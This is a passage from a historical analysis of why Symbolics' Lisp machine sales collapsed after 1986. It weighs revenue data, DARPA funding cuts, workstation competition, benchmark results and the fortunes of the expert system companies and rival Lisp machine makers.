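Growth then stopped quite suddenly. Between January and March 1986, Symbolics took in $30.8 million, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. Subtracting its nine-month revenue of $82.4 million from the total for the fiscal year leaves about $31.8 million for the last quarter, only 3 per cent more than the quarter before. Tech Monitor reported that Symbolics lost $18.1 million after special charges in the next quarter, which ended around September 1986.

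The annual revenue totals understate the fall that followed, because service revenue doubled in two years, thanks to training and consulting. Product revenue fell by 19 per cent in fiscal 1987 and another 32 per cent in fiscal 1988, to little more than half its peak.

Reports of individual quarters don't always agree. The Los Angeles Times's *Symbolics to Lease Space in Chatsworth to Rockwell* gives a loss of $19.9 million for the first half of fiscal 1988, including $13.5 million in restructuring costs. Since the company had lost $4.5 million in the first quarter, it must have lost $15.4 million in the second. Horton (1988) reposted an article by Glenn Zorpette from an engineering newspaper to an online discussion of Symbolics stock. That article puts the second-quarter loss at only $2.7 million. Zorpette may have left out the restructuring costs, but the figures still wouldn't match exactly.

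The company's return to profit is also less impressive than it looks, because it came from cutting costs faster than revenue fell. Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Posts Profit for 1st Time in 2 Years* reports earnings of $415,000 for the quarter that ended in October 1988, on revenue of $16.3 million, which it describes as almost unchanged from a year earlier. In fact, Symbolics had taken in $24 million in the same quarter of 1987. The newspaper probably compared the wrong periods, since $16.3 million is close to the average for the two quarters just before. The profit didn't last. Weinreb describes earnings as negative from 1987 to 1989, based on the students' financial charts.

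### Customers with and without military money

The press kit lists the company's main markets as industrial companies, government contractors, universities, research centres, high technology companies, AI software vendors and government agencies. Minoru Tonai, who ran the Californian side of the business, named only universities, car makers, aerospace companies and the federal government in the Los Angeles Times article *Chatsworth Firm Signs Lease for $23 Million* (1986). Neither list shows how much each group spent. The press kit puts industrial companies first, but Symbolics was trying to attract more of them, so it had a reason to do this.

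Defence contractors must have been important customers, because the newspaper attributed Symbolics's trouble partly to a slowdown in their spending when it reported the sublease to Rockwell.

Several of the best-known uses of Symbolics machines had no military connection. American Express used them for its fraud-checking system, the Authorizer's Assistant, which brought a high return. ICAD sold a program for designing mechanical products. An engineer entered the constraints on a part, and the program worked out a design that met them. Weinreb writes that the program ran only on Symbolics machines, so every buyer needed one.

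Inference had written the Authorizer's Assistant for one customer, American Express, so Symbolics's sales from it ended once American Express had enough machines. ICAD could keep bringing in new customers for as long as its program sold. Symbolics badly wanted more partners like ICAD, but according to Weinreb, no other software company ever made such a product for its machines alone.

The company also sold to animators and film-makers. Symbolics set up a graphics division in 1982 or 1983 with its own line of high-resolution colour equipment, and the ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives list it as an exhibitor at the main computer graphics conference every year from 1983 to 1992. In 1992, some time after the growth of the 1980s had ended, it was still showing a paint program and two additions to its 3D animation software.

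Other commercial uses were closer to advertising. In 1986 Symbolics gave a 3640 to TrueSports, an American motor racing team, in exchange for sponsorship. Sixteen sensors on the car recorded engine speed, suspension movement, air pressure and other data. After each test run the mechanics transferred the readings to the computer, which displayed them as colour graphics. Symbolics said programmers had written the software in 21 days and might have needed a year on a traditional computer. The machine only displayed the data at that stage, but the team hoped it would one day recommend suspension settings for a wet track.

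The same press kit mentions customers who reported productivity gains of two to ten times. Noftsker's claim that Lisp programmers were ten times as productive on his machines was therefore at the top of the range in his own company's publicity.

American Express and ICAD show that demand for Lisp machines also came from outside the military. They are much weaker evidence of the balance between military and commercial sales, because neither Weinreb nor Phillips records how many computers these customers bought. A large car maker, for example, might have had ten machines or a hundred.

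### How much DARPA bought directly

DARPA's direct purchases are easier to measure. Its Machine Acquisition Program had bought 83 Symbolics computers by December 1985, and the most expensive batch cost about $92,000 each. If all 83 had cost that much, the total would have been:

83 × $92,000 = $7.6 million

This is 6.7 per cent of Symbolics's revenue for fiscal 1986. The true share was smaller, because the purchases began in March 1984 and spanned parts of three fiscal years. The same sum is 4.2 per cent of the combined revenue of $183.2 million for fiscal 1985 and 1986. The price is also too high for many of the machines, since DARPA paid only $54,600 each for the twenty in its second order.

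The spending records support this estimate. By March 1986 the programme had spent $8.4 million on equipment from all manufacturers, so it could not have paid Symbolics much more than $7.6 million.

Counting computers instead of dollars gives a similar result. Symbolics had installed more than 2,000 systems at over 450 sites by May 1986, and DARPA's 83 Symbolics machines equal about 4 per cent of 2,000. The industry journalist Harvey Newquist, whom the students quote, estimated in 1988 that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes worldwide. The 83 machines were 1.2 per cent of these, and adding the 16 that the programme bought from other manufacturers raises its share to only 1.4 per cent.

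Newquist's estimate looks reasonable. Tech Monitor reported around late 1987 that Symbolics claimed 4,000 installed machines in its 3600 series, which would be 57 per cent of his total. Phillips cites a trade magazine's August 1986 estimate that Symbolics had 58 per cent of a $200 million market for Lisp machines, or $116 million, which is very close to the company's actual revenue for fiscal 1986. Phillips also writes, apparently relying on Tom Knight, that Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 3600s. Knight may have been thinking of one model, or of an earlier date.

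None of this measures how much DARPA money reached Symbolics by other routes. If a professor bought a Lisp machine with an ordinary DARPA grant, or a defence contractor bought one with contract money, Symbolics would record a sale to the university or the contractor, and the Machine Acquisition Program would have no record of it. A small figure for central purchases therefore doesn't contradict Weinreb's claim about DARPA grants.

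Some purchases would be hard to classify even with the invoices. Lockheed paid half the cost of its work on the Pilot's Associate, so the government and Lockheed's shareholders would each have paid for part of any Symbolics machine it bought for the project. A software company might have bought a machine to develop an expert system tool under a DARPA contract, then used the same machine to prepare a version for banks.

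Strategic Computing was supposed to raise DARPA's annual budget for AI research to $44 million, equal to 39 per cent of Symbolics's revenue in fiscal 1986. That is a loose upper limit on what the company could have received from this budget, which also had to pay researchers and software companies. The military as a whole could have contributed more, because DARPA's applications projects and the armed services had money of their own. Half of Symbolics's revenue that year would have been $57 million, seven and a half times the highest estimate for the central purchases. Defence contractors might have spent that much, but it was more than DARPA's entire planned budget for AI research.

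### Why customers put up with so much

The students explained the forgiving market by the leniency of the officials who handed out SDI money, but the sales figures have other explanations.

Many buyers were spending somebody else's money. This was true of researchers on grants from any agency and, to some extent, of engineers in large companies whose directors had decided they needed an AI group. A corporation that bought a Symbolics machine with no clear use in mind would not notice for some time that it was a poor fit, because nobody had yet tried to use it for a specific task.

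Customers also had few alternatives. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Its 1984 sales were $10 million. Weinreb remembered that Symbolics rarely competed with LMI for an order. Texas Instruments did not introduce its Explorer until 1984.

Xerox is the best test of how much buyers cared about price. In August 1985 it released two Lisp machines at $9,995 and $15,865, a fraction of what Symbolics charged. Symbolics's revenue then grew by two-thirds in a year, while Xerox had 9 per cent of the market in the 1986 estimate. The Symbolics machines were more powerful and had better software, so their buyers were not necessarily careless, but few can have been very sensitive to price.

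Demand was also greater than the factory could meet. Graylin and colleagues write that for a few years the company's main obstacle to higher revenue was building enough machines. In these conditions, mistakes may not show up in the sales figures. If a customer tires of waiting and cancels, the next one in the queue takes the machine. Current sales also stay the same if the salespeople have neglected to find out what customers will want next year.

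High margins removed the remaining pressure. David Moon, the Symbolics designer, told the students that in the late 1980s "the age of 80% gross margins in the computer industry was vanishing". Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after subtracting the cost of making the product. Moon was describing the industry, and Symbolics's own margin may have been different, but his figure helps show how the business worked.

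Suppose a machine sells for $100,000 and costs $20,000 to make, which leaves $80,000 for research, salespeople and offices. If a competitor forces the price down to $50,000 and the machine still costs $20,000 to make, only $30,000 is left. Halving the price cuts the money for everything else by more than 60 per cent, so the company must sell 2.7 times as many machines to pay for the same research department.

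Symbolics seems to have had this problem after 1986. If its own counts are right, it installed about as many machines in the year and a half after May 1986 as in all the years before. Its revenue fell over the same period, so the average customer must have paid much less. The company had introduced cheaper models in 1986, such as the 3620 at $49,900, and it needed to sell far more of them than it did.

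The 3670 is an example of how much Symbolics's customers would tolerate. In 1984 the company began taking orders for this model before it was ready, and customers who had been about to buy a 3600 waited for it instead. As revenue dried up, the board brought back Noftsker, who had stepped down as chief executive that April. Phillips, relying on Newquist's history of the industry, writes that Noftsker shipped 3670s that did not work so that he could record the sales, then had them repaired. Symbolics went public the same year, and its revenue kept climbing.

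The company's investors were stricter than its customers. Symbolics had planned to ship the original 3600 in July 1982, but in November it still had no working machine, and the venture capitalists refused to provide more money without one. Howard Cannon, a young programmer, flew to Los Angeles and got three machines running, and the company rewarded him with a Porsche. An employee lent Symbolics enough cash to survive until the investors paid.

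By the middle of the decade the market was forgiving only up to a point, and some customers were strict. The Information Sciences Institute tested every machine it bought for DARPA before passing it on. Phillips reports that Texas Instruments won an order for 400 Lisp machines from the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT, where the Lisp machine was first developed, at prices that Symbolics and LMI could not match. The order was for nearly five times as many machines as DARPA's programme had bought from Symbolics by the end of 1985.

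### What the easy sales concealed

The students asked former employees what Symbolics had been trying to do and got a different answer from almost everyone. Noftsker said that "we were always a workstation company… we were never an AI company", but the 1985 annual report had described Symbolics as a maker of computer systems for artificial intelligence. Moon thought the aim was to help people write very complicated software quickly, and admitted that another influential goal had been to have fun with far-out ideas.

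Disagreement about Symbolics's purpose affected what it built. Within about three years of its founding, the company was selling a Pascal compiler, an algebra program and colour graphics equipment as well as Lisp machines. It later made its own monitors and worked on laser printers, networking and electronic mail. Each product needed engineers to maintain it, whether or not it helped to sell computers.

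The engineers had a sensible reason to start making monitors, since no supplier had the type of high-resolution screen they wanted. At most companies, senior managers would have decided whether entering the monitor business was worth the money, but according to the students, the researchers at Symbolics pushed the decision through. Moon later said that the screens had been "really secondary to the main goal" and might have led the programmers to waste time on experiments with windows. He thought other companies had produced better and cheaper versions of several of these technologies a few years later.

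Howard Shrobe, an engineer at Symbolics and later a professor at MIT, told the students that the usual relationship between managers and researchers was reversed at the company, where he felt it was "research and development that had a hard time controlling the general management". The students add that in 1987 the company spent twice the industry average on research. If this means twice the usual share of revenue, falling sales explain part of the excess, since the same spending is a larger share of a smaller revenue.

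Symbolics's high margins did not turn into high profits. Its revenue averaged $25.8 million a quarter in the first half of fiscal 1986. It earned $3.1 million in the second quarter according to Tech Monitor, or $1.4 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Lays Off 40 Workers in Chatsworth*. The company was therefore keeping about 5 to 12 cents of each dollar during its best year. The students describe lavish offices, company cars and salaries above the industry norm, and Weinreb agreed that Symbolics had spent money "like a lottery winner".

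It also kept hiring after sales had levelled off. The company had 800 employees in May 1986. Early the next year it laid off 160, which Tech Monitor reported as 17 per cent of the workforce, so the total must have reached about 940 by then.

The factory was a more lasting mistake. In January 1986 Symbolics announced a ten-year, $23 million lease on 228,000 square feet in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles. It already had 95,000 square feet there and expected to increase its local staff from 235 to 300 within a year. The move was due around August, in the quarter when the company lost $18.1 million. Two years later Symbolics sublet 97,000 square feet to Rockwell, slightly more than it had in Chatsworth before the lease. It was also subletting 120,000 square feet of offices and laboratories in Massachusetts. By October 1988 it had about 150 employees left in Chatsworth.

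Former employees disagree about whether it was a mistake for Symbolics to manufacture in California when its main research group was in Massachusetts. The students blame the arrangement for extra costs and poor communication. They report that it arose because the manufacturing manager lived in California and the company's president had a home there. Some investors wanted to combine the two sites, and the managers' refusal made it harder to raise money. Weinreb, who worked on software in Massachusetts, called the separation "a real problem".

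Knight told Phillips that the arrangement had worked remarkably well, because each group knew its responsibilities and the designers could work in peace. That may be true of the designers' daily work, but the arrangement was less obviously good for the product, which needed people who understood both the design and the production line. The students write that few of the company's engineers had experience turning a prototype into something a factory could build cheaply. When the 3600 would not work in 1982, somebody had to fly across the country to fix it.

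The students write that Symbolics's later machines, based on the Ivory chip, were about two years late. The earlier delay to the 3600 had nearly bankrupted the company, but it seems to have lost few customers, since they had almost nothing else to buy. By the time the Ivory machines arrived, customers had other choices.

### The machines that Symbolics's customers' customers needed

Symbolics was best at building development machines, but a successful expert system also needs delivery machines for the people who use the finished program, and they usually far outnumber the programmers. Suppose a bank has five programmers working on a system for 200 loan officers. It might spend $500,000 on the programmers' computers, at $100,000 each. Buying the same computer for every loan officer, most of whom would never use the debugger, would cost another $20 million.

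Other companies had seen the need for something simpler. *AI Emerges From the Shadows*, a trade article apparently from 1983, describes a $40,000 expert system from General Electric that helped railway workers find faults in locomotives. The price included a small general-purpose DEC computer, and two railway companies were already trying the system. General Electric was selling help with repairs, which the railways could use without learning Lisp or buying a Lisp machine.

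Patrick Winston, the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, told the students that neglect of the delivery market had doomed Symbolics from the beginning. He thought it would have run into trouble even without the wider collapse in AI. Its engineers were poorly placed to notice the problem because they used Symbolics machines all day and assumed they understood the customer, who in the early years was much like them. The sales staff were the most likely to hear from a bank that it had other requirements, but the company brought them in only when a product was ready for manufacture.

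Symbolics did try to make cheaper ways of running finished programs. The students describe a project with Intel to run Lisp programs on computers with Intel's 386 processor. The board cancelled it in the mid-1980s when missed deadlines forced the company to save money. The investors also made Symbolics delay or cut work on a single-chip processor that could have lowered the price of its workstations. The researchers had let costs get out of hand, but the people who then cut costs chose some of the wrong projects to cut, so the researchers were not solely to blame for the lack of delivery machines.

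The company later returned to the idea with Cloe, software that let customers write a program on a Symbolics machine and run it on an ordinary computer. Around late 1988, Tech Monitor reported that the version for running programs on 386 personal computers cost $625 a copy, falling to $60 for large orders. At the lowest price, Symbolics would have had to sell 600 copies to match the revenue from one $36,000 machine, the cheapest in the 3600 series at the time. Software costs very little to copy, so the profit might have compared better, but sales of the personal computer version would have had to be enormous to support a company with hundreds of employees and a half-empty factory.

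For the same reason, the students may be too confident that selling the software separately would have saved Symbolics. They are probably right that some customers wanted its programming tools but not its hardware, and the company did not switch completely to software until 1993. But much of that software relied on the special processor. Moving it to other computers would have taken years, and customers who bought the software alone would no longer have needed a machine costing tens of thousands of dollars.

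### Where Weinreb disagreed

Weinreb accepted most of the students' criticism of how Symbolics was run. He agreed that its goals were unclear, its research was scattered and its products had too many features, and said he should have mentioned the confusion over goals in his own explanation. Besides his objection about Star Wars, he disputed a few specific points.

The students write that Symbolics looked for a chief executive during its years of growth and interviewed more than forty candidates without hiring any. Weinreb was "pretty sure" that the search began only when the trouble started. Noftsker stepped down and then returned in 1984, which suggests that the board was unhappy with the management well before sales fell, but doesn't prove that it was looking for a chief executive. In May 1986 he was still both chairman and president. That December, the company hired Brian Sear from outside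 as chief operating officer.

Weinreb also dismissed as hyperbole the students' suggestion that there may have been more Lisp machines than Lisp programmers. They took the idea from Newquist, who raised it only as a possibility and gave no count of programmers. Many machines certainly stood idle in companies that had bought them out of curiosity, but a laboratory where three people shared one machine would have lowered the ratio of machines to programmers.

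A more important disagreement is over whether anyone at Symbolics thought about customers beyond the research laboratories. Francis Feeney, one of the company's lawyers, told a magazine in 1988 that he didn't think anyone had asked what would happen once that market was full. Weinreb replied that the company had always intended to sell through firms that would build Symbolics machines into their own products, and that the phrase "VARs and OEMs", the trade's abbreviations for such firms, was "practically a mantra". The press kit supports him, since it lists agreements with such resellers among the company's sales channels in 1986. ICAD was the only real success to come from this plan.

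Sear complained that the founders loved "leapfrog technologies" and neglected existing customers. Weinreb denied this, saying that the staff had worked hard to look after customers and that many former users were still nostalgic for the machines. Sear had fought Noftsker for control of the company and Weinreb had helped create its software, so neither was impartial. When Symbolics cut a tenth of its staff in January 1988, it told Tech Monitor that it would still hire more people for customer service.

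## Why sales fell

Symbolics's revenue stopped growing in spring 1986, and the company made a large loss that summer. According to the May 1988 trade article reposted by Horton, Lisp machine sales had been brisk until about a year and a half earlier, and Symbolics's competitors Texas Instruments and Xerox had sold few since.

People involved have blamed cheaper workstations, cuts in military funding, disappointment with expert systems and a shortage of Lisp programmers. All four problems were real, but they would have affected different customers at different times, so dates and budgets can help to separate their effects.

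| Explanation | What should have happened if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Cheaper workstations | Customers who still had money and still used Lisp bought other computers instead, and every Lisp machine maker suffered. |
| Less military money | Budgets fell before orders did, by enough to explain the lost sales. |
| Disappointment with expert systems | Companies selling expert system software lost business at the same time as Symbolics or earlier. |
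| Too few Lisp programmers | Symbolics sold fewer machines even after cutting its prices, and demand for Lisp on other computers stalled as well. |

### Prices and speeds

In 1988 Symbolics 3600-series systems cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun's workstations started at $14,000, so the cheapest Symbolics machine was 2.6 times the price of the cheapest Sun. The difference was probably smaller for a Lisp programmer, because the cheapest Sun was unlikely to have enough memory for large Lisp programs, and the Lisp software cost extra. When IntelliCorp adapted its expert system tool KEE to personal computers that year, it needed a computer with ten megabytes of memory and a 100-megabyte disk, which Phillips describes as a very powerful machine for the time. Tom Knight told Phillips that a Symbolics machine cost about twice as much as a comparable Sun, though he thought it was much better.

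Symbolics had already narrowed the price gap with workstations. In early 1986, when DARPA's researchers began switching to Suns, a Lisp machine cost three to four times as much as a workstation. Sales kept falling even as the gap closed, partly because workstations were becoming much faster.

People usually compared them using a set of short programs developed by Richard Gabriel, who also co-founded Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for workstations. His *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems* reports tests he carried out between February 1981 and October 1984. The best-known program, TAK, measures how fast a computer can call functions and do simple arithmetic. It starts with the numbers 18, 12 and 6 and calls itself about 64,000 times, subtracting 1 from one of the numbers at most steps, before returning 7.

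Gabriel finished his study before Sun's faster workstations came out, but they appear in GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential table from about the end of 1987. GigaMos had bought the remains of LMI that year and was developing its own Lisp processor, so it had no reason to overstate Sun's speed. The Symbolics machine in this selection is a 3600 with a unit that fetched instructions ahead of time.

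| Test (time in seconds) | Symbolics 3600 | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 | TI Explorer II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAK | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| TAKR: TAK spread over 100 copies of the function | 0.43 | 0.36 | – | 0.30 |
| STAK: TAK with its numbers in Lisp's "special" variables | 2.30 | 1.14 | 0.66 | 1.62 |
| CTAK: TAK returning its results by Lisp's "throw" operation | 5.04 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

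The Sun 3/260, which used a standard Motorola 68020 processor, was 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics machine on TAK but only 1.2 times as fast on TAKR. The Sun kept recently used instructions in a cache, a small fast memory, and TAKR's hundred functions take up more of it than TAK's one. Real Lisp programs were large, so TAKR is probably the better guide. Moon's 1987 test suggests a similar figure. In that test, the Symbolics 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as a 68020 running at 10 megahertz. The Sun 3/260's processor ran at 25 megahertz, which would have made the Sun about 1.2 times as fast as the 3640.

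The Sun 4/260, which had Sun's new SPARC processor, was more than five times as fast as the Symbolics machine on the TAK benchmark. Symbolics responded with the Ivory chip, which it expected to be three times as fast as its existing processors. At that speed, Ivory would have run TAK in about 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the Sun, which had already been on sale for a year when the first Ivory machines came out.

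These tests probably favour the workstations somewhat, because programmers often turned off type checks on standard processors to get the best times. They also don't measure the debugger and other tools that made a Symbolics machine pleasant to use. But not every user valued those tools as highly as the company did. The programmer Paul Graham, quoted by lemonodor, found Lucid's Lisp on a Sun as fast as a Symbolics machine, but said he switched mainly because Lisp machines were too complicated. Their manuals filled a whole shelf, and each part of the software seemed to have every possible feature.

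### Lisp on ordinary processors

A Symbolics processor had special circuits to check whether a value was an integer, a list or something else. Compilers for standard processors could do much of this work with little extra computation if they stored the values in the right form.

For example, a compiler can multiply every small integer by four before storing it, so that its last two binary digits are always 00, and give addresses of lists a different ending, such as 01. To add 3 and 2, the program adds 12 and 8. The result, 20, is already the stored form of 5, so the program doesn't have to remove a tag or put one back. The program can also check both types at once by combining the two values with an OR operation, which gives a 1 wherever either value has a 1. The last two digits of the result are 00 only if both values are integers.

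Lists also need little extra work. An address ending in 01 is one higher than the true address. Most processors can add or subtract a small constant while reading from memory, so the compiler includes the correction in the instruction that fetches the item.

The SPARC processor had an addition instruction that checked the last two digits itself. Withington, who worked at Symbolics, noted in 1991 that several of the newest processors had some support for tags. Many also had large sets of registers, the fastest storage in a processor, which served much the same purpose as the special stack memory in a Lisp machine. Mass-produced chips therefore offered some of the best ideas in Symbolics's hardware.

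The advantage of mass production was harder to match. Withington explained that Lisp machines were always a few generations behind in chip technology because their makers sold too few to pay for the latest chips. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 5,000 computers has to recover $4,000 from each, while one that sells 500,000 has to recover only $40. The larger company can also afford to start on the next design sooner.

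If standard processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, as in the popular version of Moore's law that Phillips uses, a Lisp machine that was 2.1 times as fast would lose its lead in about nineteen months. The Ivory machines were about two years late. At that rate, standard processors would have become 2.5 times as fast during the delay, offsetting most of the threefold improvement that Symbolics expected from the new chip.

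Special hardware could still be faster. GigaMos timed its processor, the K, at 0.032 seconds on the TAK benchmark, which would have made it 2.5 times as fast as the Sun 4/260. But GigaMos collapsed before it could sell the K, and a small company would have needed another new processor within two or three years to stay ahead.

### The cuts of 1986

DARPA's computing budget fell sharply at almost the same time as Symbolics stopped growing. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. Roland and Shiman report that the law cut $11.7 billion from the 1986 budget, half of it from the Pentagon. Reagan exempted SDI, so other military programmes had to absorb its share of the cuts. Congress had also just cut defence research.

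In January 1986 DARPA's two main computing offices had a combined budget of $244.5 million. By July, when they had merged, it was $169.4 million, 31 per cent less. The Strategic Computing part fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. DARPA's leaders made the cuts to computing worse by protecting other projects. James Tegnalia, who had been acting director in late 1985, was much more interested in weapons than in computers and kept taking money from the computing budget for a programme on tank armour.

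The timing of the cuts fits the fall in sales fairly well, since Symbolics's revenue grew fast until March 1986. But revenue reflects deliveries, and customers often ordered months in advance. Orders may have started to weaken in early 1986 or even late 1985, before researchers felt most of the cuts. The published accounts do not include orders, so it is hard to say whether the cuts or the drop in orders came first.

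The amounts are stronger evidence that DARPA's cuts were not the main cause. Symbolics's product revenue fell by $19.5 million in fiscal 1987. DARPA's computing offices lost $75.1 million, so the cuts could explain the whole fall only if 26 per cent of that money had been meant for Symbolics machines. That share is far too high, because the budget also paid for self-driving vehicles, chip research, networks and many people's salaries. DARPA's Machine Acquisition Program spent only a little over $15 million on computers from all manufacturers between 1984 and 1992.

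AI also escaped the worst of the cuts. Its share of the Strategic Computing budget for 1986 fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987, more than DARPA had planned to spend before the crisis. Funding for parallel computing fell by about half over the same period, from nearly $40 million to $20.7 million. This may have cost Symbolics a few sales, because some parallel computers needed a Lisp machine to operate them. But AI researchers were much more important customers, and the ones in Strategic Computing were buying Suns.

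Strategic Computing received $132 million in 1988, the most it ever got in one year. Symbolics's product revenue fell by about a third in its 1988 fiscal year, which overlapped with DARPA's by nine months.

Money from the rest of the military is harder to trace. The Los Angeles Times mentioned a slowdown among defence contractors, which could have hurt Symbolics more than DARPA's cuts did, but there are no figures for how much less those contractors spent on Lisp machines.

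### Jack Schwartz and AI

The most severe cuts to DARPA's AI research came later. In September 1987, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office. He thought DARPA's budget was too small to force a technology forward. He compared the agency to a surfer who has to wait for a good wave, and thought its previous leaders had acted like swimmers struggling against the current.

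Schwartz thought parallel computing was a promising field to fund and AI was not. Existing AI methods worked on small problems but failed on larger ones, and he thought no amount of money could guarantee the new ideas AI needed. He visited research groups and asked them to justify their funding. At Carnegie Mellon, the staff showed him three years of measured progress in speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and language, but he replied that he saw no new ideas.

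DARPA's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, but gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's vehicle.

These cuts came after Symbolics's sales had started to fall. The company had lost more than $25 million in the fiscal year before Schwartz arrived. His cuts to AI and robotics came to about $16 million over two years, while Symbolics's product revenue fell by $26.5 million in fiscal 1988 alone. Weinreb, who said DARPA's cuts had been very important, dated them to the late 1980s. The cuts probably made it harder for Symbolics to recover, but they cannot have caused the original fall.

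The collapse of the Lisp machine market may also have influenced DARPA. Roland and Shiman write that Schwartz brought to DARPA a hostility towards AI that had built up in the wider computer industry, partly because of that collapse.

### Trouble at the expert system companies

The leading American sellers of expert system software were Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Inference and Teknowledge, nicknamed the "Gang of Four". All four lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. According to Phillips, Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million. It laid off employees, sold its government division for $1.5 million and merged with American Cimflex, a manufacturing software company that also had financial problems. Carnegie Group had never made a profit by 1989, and Inference survived from 1988 to 1990 mainly through consulting.

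Palladian, a smaller company, did worse. It had raised more than $20 million to build programs that advised managers on investments and factories. By August 1987, when its founder resigned, its revenue was only about $1 million to $2 million a year. It had charged $136,000 for a single copy of its factory program, but later sold the program outright to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Palladian closed in May 1989.

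Customers often found the software harder to put into use than to demonstrate. A bank that bought a shell had to write all the rules itself and update them as its products changed. The program also needed customer records, which were usually in a database on another computer. The bank's programmers had to connect that database to Lisp, but few of them knew the language, and those who did could ask for very high salaries.

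Teknowledge's small tool, M.1, was incompatible with its larger one, S.1, so a company that outgrew M.1 had to enter its rules again in S.1. Even the successful American Express system took six months to reach a first prototype with 520 rules, with considerable help from Inference. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use.

Thomas Martin, who ran the AI programme at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, said in the article reposted by Horton that people had "vastly underrated" the training that Lisp machines and expert systems required. A company whose first project never got past the prototype had no reason to buy more of either.

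Disappointment with expert systems must have cost Symbolics repeat orders, but most of it became visible too late to explain the events of 1986. Weinreb dated the backlash to around 1988. In 1989, when Symbolics's product revenue had already fallen by nearly half from its peak, IntelliCorp still made a profit of almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million. Some customers had probably lost interest earlier without saying so, but there was still a market for expert system software after most of the demand for Lisp machines had gone.

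The software companies were also moving to other computers, so even a company satisfied with its expert system might not buy another Lisp machine. At the end of 1985, in the middle of Symbolics's best year, Teknowledge announced that it would give up Lisp and write its products in C. Palladian adapted its financial program to Apollo workstations in March 1987, hoping that a lower price would attract more customers. By 1989 Inference's main product ran on personal computers and IBM mainframes, and a customer with simple needs could buy VP-Expert for $99.

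### Were there enough Lisp programmers?

Symbolics was still finding plenty of customers in 1987, but it was running out of people who would pay $100,000 for a machine. The company's own figures show the number of installed machines roughly doubling between May 1986 and the end of 1987. Even if those figures are too high, they don't support Phillips's view that almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already owned one by 1987.

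Some established customers also wanted more computers but were no longer sure they should buy them from Symbolics. In February 1987 an employee of NASA's Ames Research Center posted a message headed *Best LISPM/WorkStation?* (1987) to several electronic discussion groups. The centre's AI branch had seven Symbolics machines and a Symbolics file server. It planned to buy several more workstations and was considering computers from Texas Instruments, Xerox, Sun, DEC, LMI and Apollo. It wanted to know whether its existing machines gave it the best productivity for the money. The message is evidence of only one customer's doubts.

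The small number of Lisp programmers limited how far the market could grow. A Stanford University report, which includes Acuff's *Performance of Two Common Lisp Programs On Several Systems* (1989) as an appendix, describes the equipment in the laboratory where Acuff worked. The laboratory specialised in AI and received money from DARPA, but it did much of its routine computing on 80 Macintosh II computers, only 15 of which had a Texas Instruments board with a special processor for Lisp. In an ordinary company the proportion would have been far lower.

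### What happened to the other manufacturers

Symbolics's three main competitors in the Lisp machine market in 1986 were LMI, with a 13 per cent share, Texas Instruments, with 12 per cent, and Xerox, with 9 per cent. They had different managers, prices and sources of money, so their experience helps to show how much of Symbolics's trouble was its own fault.

LMI failed first. It had raised about $40 million from investors but had not made a profit since 1980, and in 1985 it was losing customers to Symbolics. In summer 1986, the people who had built its expert system for controlling industrial processes left to start Gensym. LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. It had sold only one machine to DARPA's purchasing programme by the end of 1985, so losing those orders could not have ruined it. GigaMos bought what remained of LMI in June, then failed because of an unrelated lawsuit. Gensym,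 which sold only software, did much better and had annual revenue of $35 million by 1999.

General-purpose workstations had advantages over Lisp machines besides price. Xerox sold the cheapest Lisp machines, including one that cost $9,995 in 1985, less than the cheapest Sun three years later. Yet it moved its AI business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and closed that company in 1989. A Sun could run a large and growing collection of software written for Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers used. Weinreb thought this was one of the main reasons for Sun's success. A customer could use the same computer for Lisp, databases and documents, whereas a Lisp machine was hard to justify for anything but Lisp.

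Texas Instruments had more money than the other Lisp machine makers and a good start. In 1985 Sperry, another computer company, agreed to buy $42 million of its Explorer Lisp machines over three years, when the entire Lisp machine market was worth about $85 million a year. In March 1988 Texas Instruments introduced the microExplorer, a Macintosh II with a Lisp chip, for $15,000 to $25,000. It was about two and a half times as fast as the original Explorer, which had cost $40,000. Macintosh owners could add the Lisp equipment for $10,000. Texas Instruments was offering nearly everything customers seemed to want, including a low price and an ordinary computer alongside the special processor, but it dropped the Explorer line in early 1991.

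Symbolics made serious mistakes of its own, such as leasing buildings it could not fill. But Texas Instruments, which could afford to lose money on Lisp machines for years, also found too few customers. Better management might have let Symbolics survive as a smaller company or a software business, but probably could not have saved the $100,000 Lisp machine.

### Symbolics after 1986

Cheaper workstations explain the start of the decline better than military cuts, expert systems or a shortage of programmers, although these other problems then made it worse. Once customers could buy a Sun instead, Symbolics had to lower its prices, so each sale left less money for research. This made it harder to finish the Ivory chip, and the delay gave standard processors more time to catch up. Software companies followed their customers to other computers, so fewer programs required a Symbolics machine.

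The company also suffered from its association with AI. Withington wrote that many commercial customers had come to regard AI as "snake oil" and blamed Lisp. Lisp's bad reputation hurt the Lisp machine, as did the belief that the machine was useful only for Lisp. Some owners hid their machines from their company's computing department, which wanted everyone to use approved equipment.

Symbolics was slow to accept what was happening. Weinreb remembered that he and his colleagues had felt only scorn for anyone who wrote an expert system in C. Staff who questioned the need for special hardware risked being told they didn't understand.

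Noftsker and Brian Sear, the company's president, disagreed over how to respond. Sear wanted to concentrate on Symbolics' existing machines, even though they were losing sales to Sun, while Noftsker wanted to develop new hardware, which the company could no longer afford. They took the argument to the board, and both left in January 1988, having resigned according to Phillips.

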